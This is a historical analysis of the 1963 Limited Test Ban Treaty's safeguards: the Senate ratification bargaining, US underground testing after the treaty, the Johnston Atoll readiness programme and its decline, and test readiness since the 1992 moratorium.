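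The administration's allies resisted these proposals because other governments would have had to respond to them. More than 90 countries had signed a text that the three original parties had already settled. Tower's inspection proposal would have reopened the dispute that had blocked a comprehensive ban for five years. The University Daily Kansan's *Goldwater Ties A-Treaty to Cuba Policy* (1963) reported Senator Jacob Javits's argument that Goldwater's proposal would push Khrushchev back toward Mao Zedong. That would have ended the Sino-Soviet split, which the Joint Chiefs valued.

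The letter offered assurances to worried senators without involving Moscow. Kennedy's fifth assurance covered Cuba, the subject of Goldwater's reservation, and committed only the United States. The safeguards had the same advantage, since a government can fund its own laboratories without the other side's permission.

### Whether the safeguards won votes

On 24 September the Senate consented to ratification by 80 votes to 19. Medalia writes that the assurances were instrumental in winning Dirksen's support, and with it the Senate's. Other evidence suggests that the treaty would have passed anyway. N.Z.P.A.-Reuter's *Test Ban Treaty* reported that on 29 July, two weeks before the Chiefs agreed on the safeguards, officials were predicting at least 80 votes and possibly 83, with about 20 senators firmly opposed. The final count was at the bottom of that range, but 15 of the 80 supporters would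 still have had to change sides to defeat the treaty. Time's *Foreign Relations* described the outcome as never in serious doubt, apart from the size of the majority.

The forecast is not conclusive, though, because officials in July may well have assumed that the Chiefs would end up supporting the treaty, and that support depended partly on the safeguards. If the Chiefs had testified against the treaty, fifteen senators could easily have turned against it too. So the safeguards probably mattered more for keeping the military's support than for persuading individual senators.

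Senators' statements in the debate support the same conclusion. In *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), a section of the Congressional Record for 11 September, Vance Hartke of Indiana cited Kennedy's assurances to explain his support. He expected the Soviets to break the treaty and wanted the United States ready to test when they did. But he also said the treaty would be useful if it lasted "just a day or a week or a month", because of the fallout it would prevent. That was reason enough to vote for it even without a readiness programme. Another senator, speaking on 6 September, mentioned official assurances but reluctantly supported the treaty because 86 countries had already signed and he thought rejection could destroy the American claim to moral leadership.

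Medalia's analysis of ratification bargains helps explain why Kennedy made concessions that he may not have needed. Medalia argues that debate rarely changes senators' votes on a treaty, but bargaining often does. If a treaty is one vote short, the last senator has enormous power to set terms, and the other 66 must decide whether to accept them. Kennedy was in a stronger position in 1963, but he was bargaining mainly with the Chiefs and Dirksen, each of whom could bring or lose many votes at once. He also wanted more than a bare two-thirds. At his news conference he said that the United States could not offer much leadership if the Senate failed to approve the treaty by the "widest possible margin".

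### Whether Kennedy paid too much

Some supporters of arms control thought the safeguards went too far. Several witnesses at the hearings said that, with so much emphasis on safeguards, the treaty might speed up the arms race. They had some grounds for concern, because the administration said it would expand underground testing beyond what it had planned for the 1964 fiscal year. The FAS Newsletter also noted reports that senators' reluctance was holding back Kennedy's plans for further agreements. Kennedy's first assurance also suggested that further agreements would be delayed, since he had promised to keep testing underground until other nations' policies changed enough to allow a comprehensive ban.

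Most of the technical witnesses replied that the arms race need not speed up. The treaty would still prevent some developments, such as tests of very large weapons, and nothing in it required a big increase in permitted work. The United States would have continued underground testing even without the safeguards, so they were not responsible for all the testing that followed.

The reply is stronger for readiness than for underground testing. Keeping a test site on standby costs money but produces no new weapons unless somebody uses the site. Safeguard A, the underground testing program, was meant to improve weapons. Kennedy gave the treaty's critics continued weapons development as well as insurance against Soviet cheating. If insurance had been the only aim, Safeguards C and D, with healthy laboratories, would have provided much of it.

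### Safeguards in later test-ban treaties

The Chiefs asked for more in 1978, when President Jimmy Carter's administration was negotiating a comprehensive ban. Carter had decided to propose a treaty of fixed length, after which the United States could test again for safety and reliability only. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing, Proliferation, Weapons* (1980) records their objections. On 29 June they considered a three-year version, after which underground testing would resume with no limit on the number or purpose of tests, and any replacement treaty would need the Senate's consent. The Chiefs thought this was less risky than a five-year ban with no assured testing afterwards, but that the risk was still serious. They said a safeguards programme could partly offset it if the programme assured that testing would resume when the treaty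 ended.

The 1978 terms reversed the default. The ban had continued under Safeguard C unless a president decided to resume testing, but now testing would resume unless the governments agreed on a new treaty and the Senate approved it. In September the Chiefs questioned how much a ban of three to five years, with an announced option to resume, would discourage other countries from developing nuclear weapons. They preferred a treaty that allowed small tests, so they had reason to find fault with the alternative. But the problem is real, because a government that announces when it expects to start testing again gives others less reason to stop.

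The Senate first put safeguards into a formal resolution in 1990, when it voted 98 to 0 to approve two treaties that limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons. It attached the safeguards as a declaration. Senators had softened the language since 1963, when the Joint Chiefs wanted underground testing to be "comprehensive" and "aggressive". Testing now had to be "effective", and the United States would keep only a "basic capability" to resume banned tests. Senators also wrote that the safeguards should be consistent with national interests and resources, which left room to cut them.

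Congress soon overrode two of the promises. In 1992 it passed a nine-month moratorium on all American tests, including the underground tests the declaration had called for. The United States had still not resumed testing when Medalia wrote in 2009. In 1993 Congress banned spending on the ability to test in the atmosphere. The declaration had passed unanimously, but it could not compel later legislators to keep paying for capabilities they no longer thought necessary.

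President Bill Clinton announced six safeguards in 1995, before the United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions. Since underground tests would end, Safeguard A became a programme for checking weapons by experiment and computer simulation. Under the new sixth safeguard, the president would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty and resume testing if officials could no longer certify a weapon type essential to deterrence as safe and reliable.

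When the treaty came to a vote in 1999, Senator Joseph Biden argued that Clinton's announcement could not bind future presidents. He presented an amendment to make the safeguards conditions of the Senate's consent, which he said would "lock them in for all time". General Henry Shelton, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, testified that the chiefs supported the treaty with the safeguards. Jesse Helms, a leader of the opposition to the treaty, did not object to the safeguards, and the Senate adopted the amendment by unanimous consent. It then rejected the treaty, with 48 senators in favour, 51 against and one voting present, so the safeguards never took effect.

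In 1999, opponents could accept every safeguard and still vote no because they doubted that the United States could keep its weapons reliable without testing, or catch others who tested secretly. The 1963 treaty had left underground testing legal, which removed much of the doubt about reliability before the bargaining began. A promise to stay ready to resume testing could not do the same for a treaty that banned underground tests too.

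According to Medalia, many of the later disputes over whether governments had kept the safeguards arose because the wording was vague. It did not explain how to carry out the safeguards, so nobody could measure progress. He suggests specifying how many months the United States may take to conduct a test after deciding to resume, and having laboratory directors and critics testify each year on whether it could meet that deadline. He is more doubtful about fixing a budget, because costs and requirements change, and spending $100 million on a programme does not show that it works.

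## Keeping permitted tests and the weapons laboratories going

The Joint Chiefs did not say how many underground tests a year would count as "aggressive" under Safeguard A, or how much money would keep a laboratory modern under Safeguard B. But both safeguards covered work that the treaty left legal, so the government could begin at once.

### Test numbers before and after the treaty

The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests, July 1945 through September 1992* (2015) lists 1,026 American tests and another 28 conducted jointly with Britain. Two-thirds of the American tests took place after 1963.

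| Years | American tests | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1958 | 194 | 14 |
| 1959–1960 (moratorium) | 0 | 0 |
| 1961–1963 | 149 | 50 |
| 1964–1970 | 314 | 45 |
| 1971–1980 | 207 | 21 |
| 1981–1992 | 162 | 14 |

By the end of 1963 the United States had conducted 206 tests in the atmosphere or at high altitude, five under water and 132 underground. All 683 later tests were underground. In the seven years after the treaty, the country tested about three times as often as it had up to 1958, though slightly less often than in the rush after the moratorium.

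People outside the government could not track the exact number of tests. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Announced United States nuclear tests, July 1945--December 1991*, an earlier edition of the list, leaves out some underground tests held after the treaty because they were still secret.

The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) counts 221 Soviet atmospheric tests before the treaty. It gives 331 for the United States, but that is close to the total for American tests of every kind by then, so it probably includes underground tests. The Soviet figure may include a few too. After the treaty, the Soviet Union conducted slightly fewer than 500 underground tests before it stopped testing in 1990.

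### What underground tests could teach

The AEC conducted most American tests, usually to try out a single weapon design. The Defense Atomic Support Agency, the Pentagon's nuclear office, ran a smaller programme of effects tests, which exposed missile parts, electronics and structures to real nuclear explosions. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Defense's Nuclear Agency, 1947-1997* (2002), an official history by the office's successor, counts 23 effects tests among the 253 tests held in the five years from mid-1964.

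American planners expected Soviet defences to explode nuclear warheads close to incoming missiles above the atmosphere, where X-rays travel a long way. To imitate this underground, engineers attached a long sealed pipe to the device and pumped out the air, so radiation could reach the equipment at the far end as it would in space. The pipe then had to close before debris wrecked the equipment, but thick steel doors often failed to stop the debris. Researchers eventually learned to choose rock that carried the shock of the explosion fast enough to crush the pipe shut.

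Tests of this kind took up to two years to prepare and could cost more than $40 million each, so the armed services shared them. One test in June 1966 had 73 separate chambers.

The results were often unwelcome. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency reports that they revealed unexpected problems in the re-entry vehicles (the shells that carry warheads back through the atmosphere) of the Minuteman III, Polaris, Poseidon and Trident missiles. Some would have been major failures in a war. A few naval officers refused to believe that radiation would damage their nose cones, and feared that the findings would get their programme cancelled. The services strengthened the equipment and tested it again before putting it into use.

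In 1963 nobody was sure how much underground tests would be worth. In 1971 Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, told a Senate subcommittee in a statement that Medalia quotes that without the tests since 1963, the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles would have been at best "a fraction as effective" against defended targets. The subcommittee was studying a comprehensive test ban, which the Pentagon opposed, so Walske had a motive to stress what testing had achieved. But the faults in the re-entry vehicles suggest that he was at least partly right.

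### What they could not teach

The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned in August 1963 that some knowledge would come only from tests in the banned environments. The clearest case is the electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a high-altitude explosion that can damage electronics over thousands of square miles. In July 1962 the American test Starfish Prime disrupted street lights in Honolulu, more than 800 miles away. The tests that year revealed how serious the effect was, but the ban came before anyone had measured it fully, and an explosion in a tunnel could not reproduce it.

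Underground testing also ruled out very large explosions, although the treaty set no size limit. The National Security Archive describes a Soviet underground test of about 1.2 megatons in October 1966, which was large for an underground test but much smaller than the biggest Soviet bomb of 1961. From 1976 the US and Soviet governments kept their underground tests to 150 kilotons or less.

Under the treaty, the armed services could no longer test a complete nuclear weapon from launch to explosion. In May 1962, the submarine Ethan Allen had fired a Polaris missile with a live warhead, which flew more than 1,000 nautical miles and exploded over the Pacific. Afterward, the Navy could still launch the missile without a live warhead, and the AEC could still explode the warhead underground, but neither could test the two together.

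The Pentagon looked for substitutes for the banned tests. It set off huge piles of conventional explosive near ships and buildings, since 500 tons of TNT produce roughly the blast of a one-kiloton nuclear explosion. In November 1963 the Defense Atomic Support Agency brought 500 people to Chicago to reexamine the data from the 1962 high-altitude tests.

The Pentagon also gathered data on weapons effects from French atmospheric tests in the Pacific. In 1972 State Department officials objected that this amounted to taking part in the tests, which the treaty also forbids. Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, overruled them. Nine years after the ban, the government apparently still wanted the data enough to accept some legal and diplomatic risk.

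### Keeping the laboratories' skills

Safeguard B was based on the belief that people who stop designing and testing weapons leave, and that those who stay gradually forget how to do the work. Officials had already seen people leave. In 1946 scientists were leaving Los Alamos because the war was over, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, had to bring in Army engineers to assemble bombs. During the moratorium, Pentagon test engineers moved to other jobs and had to be called back in 1961.

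The evidence for forgetting is more recent. Medalia interviewed Barry Hannah, a Navy official who oversaw the refurbishment of the W76, a submarine missile warhead that entered service in 1978. Hannah said that restoring the process for making Fogbank, one of the warhead's materials, took considerable effort. Where engineers did not fully understand how their predecessors had made something, they copied the old process as exactly as they could. The written records evidently did not preserve everything the original makers knew.

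A steady supply of work gave the laboratories some protection, although no law reserved money for them in 1963. In the mid-1960s the Joint Chiefs directed the services to test all weapons under development for their ability to survive nearby nuclear explosions. Every new missile programme then needed underground tests, and some paid for their own experiments. Anyone who wanted to cut testing would have had to argue with the Air Force, the Army and the Navy as well as the laboratories.

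McNamara also tried to make government science a better career. After a 1961 review, he asked the services to pay technical staff more and keep officers in laboratory posts longer. In 1964 the Pentagon gave the Defense Atomic Support Agency a deputy director for science, who controlled its research budget and ranked equally with the deputy for operations. These reforms did not cover Los Alamos and Livermore, which belonged to the AEC, but they dealt with the same problem of recruiting and keeping good people.

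Staff needed work to do as well as pay. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency recalls that by about 1970 some military staff at the agency's field headquarters were begging for reassignment because they had no work.

The record after American testing stopped in 1992 is harder to interpret. Congress spent $68.9 billion between 1996 and 2008 on maintaining the weapons without tests, slightly more than presidents had requested. Yet in 2008 Robert Gates, the Secretary of Defense, complained of "a serious brain drain" among designers and technicians. Throughout this period, officials assured the president every year that the weapons were safe and reliable. Both could be true, because maintaining an existing warhead takes different skills from designing a new one.

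Underground testing also gave people practice in much of what an atmospheric series would require, including designing and assembling devices, firing them on schedule and recording signals in the instant before the explosion destroyed the sensors. The engineering firm Holmes and Narver worked at the Nevada site and was also the AEC's main support contractor for overseas tests, so some of its staff could move between the two. Work in Nevada gave little practice to the air and rocket crews, whose skills the government had to maintain separately.

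### Whether vigorous testing defeated the purpose

Many supporters of a comprehensive ban thought Safeguard A gave away most of what the treaty might have achieved. Burr and Montford argue that the treaty helped both superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Limited or Partial Test Ban Treaty (LTBT/PTBT)* (2016), agrees that the treaty did little to limit their arms race. But he thinks it slowed the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries, because underground tests cost much more.

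The arms race continued. Between 1962 and 1970 the United States went from 294 intercontinental missiles to 1,054, and the Soviet Union from 75 to 1,300. These figures are weak evidence against the safeguard, because governments can build missiles around warheads they have already tested.

Missiles with several warheads are better evidence. They needed new, small, light warheads, which the laboratories could test underground. The United States began deploying Minuteman III, its first missile able to send each warhead to a different target, in 1970. Walske was defending the test programme, but his testimony also supports its critics because, if he was right, a comprehensive ban in 1963 would have seriously held back the next generation of American missiles.

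Safeguard A did not create the demand for those missiles, however. McNamara supported multiple warheads mainly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. He would have had the same reason to want them without Kennedy's promises to the Chiefs, and the treaty would still have let him test them underground. The critics' case is therefore stronger against the treaty, for leaving underground testing legal, than against Safeguard A, for promising to make full use of it.

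They also argue that the safeguard made a comprehensive ban harder to reach. No one seriously tried to revive the idea until Carter became president in 1977. By then the armed services had relied on underground tests for more than a decade. Air Force advisers told the Carter administration that testing had to continue so that the military could investigate suspected faults in existing weapons, study weapons effects and take advantage of "new systems design opportunities", which had little to do with insurance against Soviet cheating.

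But the Pentagon had opposed a comprehensive ban well before 1963. In April of that year the Joint Chiefs argued that the United States could keep its lead only by testing energetically in every environment. The dispute over inspections had also blocked agreement since 1958. Safeguard A probably strengthened existing opposition. The end of fallout may have delayed a comprehensive ban as much as the safeguard did, since fallout was the reason most people cared about nuclear tests.

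The treaty's defenders reply that ending fallout was worth the trade-off. The United States and the Soviet Union had together conducted more than 400 atmospheric tests, and neither conducted another after signing. Despite their criticism, Burr and Montford call this "a significant international public health success". The defenders can add that the Senate might well have rejected the treaty if the Chiefs had opposed it.

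This is a good defence of the treaty and of making some concession to the Chiefs, but it does not show that the concession had to be so large. Kennedy could have offered enough testing to keep existing weapons reliable, without promising to improve them. The Chiefs would probably have resisted, because the safeguard they wrote called for tests that would improve American weapons.

### What the numbers say about cause

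The treaty probably prevented further atmospheric test series, but we cannot tell how many from the test counts. France and China refused to sign and kept testing above ground, which makes the link between the treaty and the end of superpower fallout look strong. The comparison is imperfect, because French and Chinese designers had started later and had more to learn from basic tests. The United States had also finished its last atmospheric series in November 1962, nine months before the signing, and had often paused between series before.

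The link between Safeguard A and the number of underground tests is weaker. The United States had been testing underground year-round since September 1961, almost two years before the Chiefs wrote the safeguard. The number of tests rose only slightly, from 43 in 1963 to 45 in 1964.

The number of tests later fell from 56 in 1968 to 24 in 1971 and 11 in 1989, although the promise of a "comprehensive, aggressive" programme did not change until 1990. An accident in Nevada in December 1970 stopped testing for six months, which explains part of the drop in 1971. Fewer tests did not necessarily mean less learning, since one large effects test could include dozens of experiments. Rising costs and the changing needs of the missile programmes probably influenced the pace of testing more than the wording of the safeguard did.

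## Maintaining the ability to resume banned tests

Underground testing kept weapon designers in practice but gave bomber crews, rocket teams and Pacific bases no work, so they needed a separate programme, which the government had promised to fund under Safeguard C. The AEC and the Defense Department had the programme running by 1965, cut it in 1969 and let it shrink again in 1976. Congress ended its funding in 1993.

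### What "promptly" meant in practice

The Joint Chiefs never defined "promptly", so the people who had to build the capability worked out the timing themselves. They counted from a day called GO, which the Atomic Energy Commission's *Facilities and Support Requirements Plan* (1969) defines as the date when the president authorises testing "with highest priority in the now prohibited environments". A building marked GO+30 had to be available 30 days after that date.

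In 1965 the United States became able to start dropping nuclear devices from aircraft, and firing some missiles, two months after the order to proceed ("GO"). The Atomic Energy Commission's *Nevada Operations Office Planning Directive for Off-Continent Activities* (1970) gives this date and reports that crews then maintained and exercised the capability. The government therefore took about two years to build what Kennedy had promised the Senate in September 1963. The two months did not include the time a president would spend deciding, which had been 62 days in 1961.

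In October 1968 the AEC and the Pentagon issued a National Nuclear Test Readiness Program with a schedule of proposed tests. The quickest could start two months after the order to resume testing ("GO"), and others would take up to 24 months. The schedule included air drops for the weapon designers, high-altitude explosions, naval tests, cratering experiments, and trials of complete weapons like the one the submarine Ethan Allen had carried out in 1962.

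By then the planners cared less about air drops and more about high-altitude tests. The United States was developing a missile defence that would use nuclear warheads, and the military wanted to test them at the altitudes where they would be used. One planned series, called Mighty Sky, would have measured X-ray damage, the electromagnetic pulse, and how well radar works through a nuclear fireball. Tests in Nevada tunnels could provide only some of this data. High-altitude tests had also gone worst in 1962, which was a good reason to prepare them properly. But they took the longest to prepare, so the two-month figure applied to fewer and fewer of the tests the military wanted.

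### Johnston Atoll and Hawaii

The main launch site was Johnston Atoll, which lies between Hawaii and the Marshall Islands. The 1962 rockets had flown from there, and several had failed there. Dredgers enlarged the main island from 220 to 625 acres in 1963 and 1964, according to APSNet's *Cleaning up Johnston Atoll* (2005). By the end of the decade it had launch pads, buildings for storing, checking and assembling rockets, a station for receiving their radio signals, a hangar for B-57 aircraft and an operations centre.

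The site was also contaminated with plutonium. In July 1962 officials had destroyed a malfunctioning rocket on its pad, and burning fuel carried plutonium from the warhead into cable trenches and across the launch area. Troops scraped up the top layer of coral and pushed it into the lagoon. A government survey in 2000 concluded that the dredging may have put much of that plutonium back on the land.

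Hawaii supported the atoll. NC-135 jets carrying instruments to measure explosions from the air could operate from Hickam Air Force Base on Oahu, and crews could assemble equipment at the naval air station at Barbers Point. On Kauai, the AEC had a range, acquired for the 1962 tests, for launching small rockets to collect debris samples. RB-57 aircraft were also to collect samples. Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico housed laboratory trailers and served as a base for the aircraft.

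The Atomic Energy Commission's 1969 plan also assigns location codes to about 30 other places, from Midway and Wake to Fiji, Guam and Australia, though no facilities were planned for some of them. One programme would have used Baker Island, which Austin McGuire had identified as a possible test site in 1961.

A September 1965 agreement divided the work between the Defense Department and the AEC. The Defense Department was responsible for transport, aircraft, ships, weapon delivery systems, long-distance communications, weather data and safety at the site. The AEC supplied most of the nuclear devices, armed and fired them, measured their force and protected the public outside the site. The Defense Department had the main responsibility for Johnston, and the two agencies shared most of the facilities in Hawaii.

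Many other organisations worked below them. The AEC's Nevada office managed its side of the programme from Las Vegas, and the Defense Atomic Support Agency managed the Pentagon's. Joint Task Force 8 was the military command for overseas tests. Los Alamos, Livermore and the Sandia engineering laboratory in New Mexico planned the experiments. The firm EG&G provided instruments. Holmes and Narver did the engineering and construction, and ran a planning group that kept the Gray Book, a three-volume inventory of what each test would need, what already existed, and what would have to be built after GO.

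Committees met to discuss the use of the aircraft, hazards such as fallout and flash blindness, and the waves that an explosion might send across the Pacific. A laboratory that wanted a new building had to justify it to the Nevada office, which could consult a committee before asking Holmes and Narver for a design and an estimate. This was slow, but it settled in advance many of the arguments over sites and equipment that had taken up the autumn of 1961.

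### The cuts of October 1969

In October 1969 the AEC and the Defense Department jointly decided to spend less and accept a slower restart. The Atomic Energy Commission's 1970 directive puts this down to technical reasons and pressure on budgets. The officials who explained the decision in testimony seem to have regarded Safeguard C as the one they could best afford to cut. They reported six measures:

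- The Air Force would take over Johnston Atoll, and maintain the test facilities there as cheaply as it could. Other agencies would borrow the buildings in Hawaii, or the AEC and the Pentagon would keep them at a minimum level. The testers kept the right to move back in.
- Nobody would maintain the stock of sampling rockets on Kauai, although the range would stay open and hold occasional tests.
- The instrumented aircraft would fly less and have less support.
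- Engineers would develop new instruments only as far as a prototype. The government would buy working sets after a decision to resume testing.
- Contractors would lose about half their support, keeping only enough key people for the programme to continue.
- The AEC and the Pentagon would stop holding joint exercises.

A year later most of this had happened.

| Place | What it was for | Condition in September 1970 |
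|---|---|---|
| Johnston Atoll | Launching rockets and supporting aircraft | On standby, apart from one planned rocket test; launchers removed from the pads and stored |
| Hickam Air Force Base, Oahu | Supporting instrumented aircraft | A few trailers and huts still in use; the rest lent to the base |
| Barbers Point, Oahu | Assembling and storing equipment | One assembly building and one store kept; the rest lent to the Navy |
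| Damon Tract, Oahu | Offices and storage | Most buildings and about two-thirds of the land lent to other agencies, including the Post Office |
| Kauai | Launching sampling rockets | Still operating, with Sandia in charge and paying for it |
| Kirtland Air Force Base, New Mexico | Laboratory trailers and aircraft support | Several trailers gone; others used for storage or by the remaining aircraft |

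The buildings were better preserved than the equipment in them. The AEC had disposed of most of its readiness equipment or put it to other uses. Its construction machinery on Johnston and in Hawaii was also gone, as were the vehicles and workshop equipment in Hawaii that it no longer needed. After a decision to resume testing, the AEC would have to buy or borrow most of what it needed. The planning groups had been preserved best, with seven still formally in existence, though two were under review.

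Officials acknowledged that the cuts would delay the first test and make a series take longer to complete. They expected the first tests of new devices to take five to six months from GO instead of two, and high-altitude tests for Spartan, the long-range interceptor in the missile defence, to take about 12 to 14 months. They also warned that a new series might raise unexpected questions, as the 1962 tests had, and that the testers would then need even more time.

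The new figures were less reliable than the old one. Crews had rehearsed the two-month restart, but after the joint exercises stopped, nobody could check whether five or six months was realistic. The actual time depended on how fast manufacturers could deliver instruments that existed only as prototypes. Cable had run short in 1961 even in Nevada.

Five to six months was also about how long the United States had taken to resume testing in 1962, with almost no preparation. The programme of the 1970s still had some value. The 1962 restart had relied on people who had worked on the 1958 tests, but by 1970 the United States had not run an atmospheric test for eight years, and some of the money went on making up for the lost experience. Some also went on high-altitude instruments, which the planners of 1962 had not had time to develop properly.

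The cutbacks were less severe than those before 1961, when the Pacific task force shrank from 945 authorised posts to 206, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. In 1970 the AEC still planned an active aircraft programme, and EG&G kept working on instruments for Los Alamos. The Pentagon planned to launch a Thor rocket from Johnston that September to test a vehicle for high-altitude tests. It set up a temporary task force for the launch, similar to the one used in 1962, which gave at least some people practice.

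The AEC also found other work for its specialists. A team with equipment for measuring radioactivity in the sea and in food was to help monitor Bikini, the atoll where the United States had tested in the 1950s. Contractors who studied dangerous waves were also available for Cannikin, a large underground test planned for an island off Alaska. This partly addressed Kennedy's 1962 complaint about keeping scientists on standby, but it worked only for skills that were useful elsewhere. There was little other demand for crews who could launch a nuclear warhead on a rocket.

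### Dropping the word "prompt"

In 1975 the Defense Nuclear Agency, which had succeeded the Defense Atomic Support Agency, still told Congress that its goal was "a prompt capability to resume nuclear testing in the atmosphere". The quotation appears in *A Return to U.S. Atmospheric Tests* (1976), an article in the New Zealand student newspaper Salient. According to the article, the installation on Johnston cost $12 million a year and could be ready in six months. A student newspaper is not the best source for an American defence budget, but the six-month figure matches the AEC's 1970 forecast.

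If the 1975 figure of $12 million is right, readiness was cheap. It equals $6 million to $7 million in 1960 dollars, and in 1960 the AEC was cutting its annual spending on Eniwetok from $8.6 million to about $5 million. The comparison is rough because the two sums cover different things, but the ability to resume testing in less than 12 months apparently cost about as much as the 12-month readiness that officials abandoned in 1960.

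President Ford removed "promptly" from Safeguard C in January 1976. *Radiological Cleanup of Enewetak Atoll*, a history of the work to make Eniwetok (as officials then spelled it) safe for its people to return, describes how Johnston moved to a lower state of readiness because of this change. Johnston was the replacement site for Eniwetok, which the United States had left sixteen years earlier. In April a barge took Johnston's surplus supplies to Eniwetok for the cleanup, including building materials and an aluminium-hulled landing craft. Teams of Holmes and Narver workers from Johnston also went there to help repair the camp.

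The need to conduct high-altitude tests at short notice had probably declined as well. A 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union strictly limited missile defences, which were the main reason planners had given such tests priority.

| Date | Annual cost | Restart time | What the government gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Not given | 2 months for air drops and some missile launches | Nothing yet |
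| October 1968 | Not given | 2 to 24 months, depending on the test | The earlier priority for air drops |
| October 1969 | Reduced, with contractor support cut by about half | 5–6 months for early device tests and 12–14 months for missile-defence tests, as forecast in 1970 | Joint exercises, the sampling rockets and ready stocks of instruments |
| About 1975 | $12 million | 6 months | No new cut reported |
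| January 1976 | Not given | Not given; only a "basic capability" required | The promise to be prompt, then surplus supplies and a landing craft |
| September 1984 | Not given | Not given | Nothing further; the atoll retained |
| 1993 | Congress bans spending | None | The programme |

After each step before 1993, officials could truthfully say that the United States was still able to resume testing, though it would take longer, so no single step abandoned the safeguard.

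### The Joint Chiefs' audits

The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the Secretary of Defense regular reports on whether the government was keeping the safeguards. In the fifteenth report, covering July 1975 to September 1976, they rated support for Safeguard C "adequate" but support for Safeguard A (underground testing) and Safeguard B (the laboratories) only "marginally adequate". In the sixteenth, covering October 1976 to September 1978, they rated support for B and C adequate and support for A still marginally adequate. Censors have removed the ratings for Safeguard D (detecting violations) from the published versions.

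It is odd that the Chiefs rated Safeguard C highest. The United States was running a full programme of underground tests from well-staffed laboratories, while for atmospheric testing it had only an atoll on reduced maintenance and some borrowed buildings. The report summaries do not include the Chiefs' reasons.

The most likely explanation is that the Joint Chiefs of Staff were judging Safeguard C against a lower standard. About halfway through the first of the two periods, Ford changed the requirement to a basic capability, which an atoll with stored launchers and a small staff could provide. Nobody had lowered the standard for underground testing in the same way. In March 1977 the Chiefs were still insisting on an "aggressive, comprehensive" programme, much as they had in 1963. A busy underground test site could therefore fall short of its requirement even though a nearly idle atoll comfortably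 met its own.

The timing does not settle the matter, because the fifteenth report also covered six months in which "promptly" still applied, and the Chiefs may have thought a six-month restart was prompt enough. They may also have stopped worrying much about atmospheric tests. Both reports warned that the government should put more emphasis on Safeguards B and D if a comprehensive test ban came into force, and neither warning mentioned C. Yet in 1978 the Chiefs wanted an assurance that underground testing would resume when such a ban expired, so they evidently still cared about being able to restart tests, but mainly in Nevada.

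Either way, "adequate" meant that the government was supporting the programme it had chosen. Readers could not tell from the word that the restart time had tripled since 1965 or that the joint exercises had stopped. A rating that included the restart time in months and the date of the last rehearsal would have been much more informative.

The reports were also slow. The fifteenth reached the Secretary of Defense almost ten months after the period it covered ended, and the sixteenth just over a year after. The period each report covered also grew, from 15 months to two years. If a vital piece of equipment had disappeared from Johnston in October 1976, the report covering that month would not have arrived until three years later.

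### The atoll's last years

On 24 September 1984 the Energy and Defense Departments signed a memorandum on planning and support for Safeguard C. They agreed to retain Johnston in case the United States needed to resume atmospheric testing. Research would keep some staff familiar with nuclear testing, and other experiments on Johnston and in Hawaii would keep the facilities available. The memorandum formalized a practice the AEC had begun in 1970, when it started relying on other people's projects to keep its specialists employed.

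By then the atoll had other users. According to APSNet, the military stored chemical weapons from Okinawa there after 1970, and drums of the defoliant Agent Orange from 1972. An incinerator on the island destroyed chemical weapons during the 1990s. Sharing the island helped to pay for the runway, port and power supply, but the government would have had to either move the stored nerve gas before launching nuclear warheads from Johnston or launch them next to it.

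APSNet dates the readiness programme from 1963 to 1970, but the congressional testimony of 1975, Ford's change and the memorandum of 1984 all show that it lasted longer. Still, 1970 is a fair date for the end of its most active phase. Safeguard C was meant to respond to Soviet cheating, and the Soviet Union had been gone for two years when Congress cut off the money in 1993. The Kauai range is still used to launch rockets.

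The United States kept some version of the capability for nearly 30 years and never used it. That does not by itself make it a waste, since the capability was a form of insurance. But for most of that time it was much more limited than what the Joint Chiefs had asked for in 1963.

### Readiness for underground tests since 1992

The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since September 1992, so it now has to maintain its ability to test without the regular tests once conducted under Safeguard A. The law that began the moratorium prohibited underground tests after September 1996 unless another country tested after that date. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) explains that this ban no longer applies, because India, Pakistan and North Korea have since tested, and that the moratorium continues as the policy of successive presidents.

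In November 1993, President Clinton directed the Energy Department to be able to conduct a test within two to three years. In 2003 the Senate passed a defence bill that would have shortened this to 18 months, but the official range is now 24 to 36 months from a presidential decision, the same as in 1993. A 2022 Biden administration memorandum allowed up to 36 months, the maximum under Clinton's directive, for even the simplest useful test, which would use an existing weapon and few instruments. The memorandum assumed that the government could overcome legal obstacles in time.

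How long a restart takes depends on the test's purpose. *Ready, Set, Getting to Go* (Steeves 2020) ranks the options by difficulty. Steeves was an Air Force fellow at Los Alamos and interviewed many of its testing experts, who have an interest in preserving their skills. The fastest option would be to drop an existing bomb from a bomber over the open ocean as a show of resolve. This would need no shaft and few instruments, but it would break the 1963 treaty, and there is no suitable place to do it. Exploding an existing weapon in an existing Nevada hole would take longer. Measuring the weapon's performance would also require elaborate instruments, and a new design might need a specially drilled hole.

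A Los Alamos engineer compared resuming tests to using a dimmer switch, because a president cannot simply turn testing back on. In September 1961, officials had faced a similar choice about resuming tests.

Steeves doubts that the United States could meet the two-to-three-year standard for any of the more demanding tests. At their peak, Los Alamos had about 4,000 people working on tests and the Nevada site employed another 7,000. Few people who have worked on a real test are still working, and retired scientists often guide the exercises that train their successors. Crews would need large drills, special cranes and cables sealed so that radioactive gas cannot escape along them. Las Vegas is also much larger than it was in the 1960s, so a leak would put more people at risk.

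The National Academies of Sciences concluded in a 2012 study that environmental, health and safety rules would take up more of the time needed to resume testing than repairing facilities or preparing the test. A president could declare a national emergency and waive those rules. The published restart time is therefore partly a political choice, as it was in 1961, and a president might shorten it by accepting more risk to the public.

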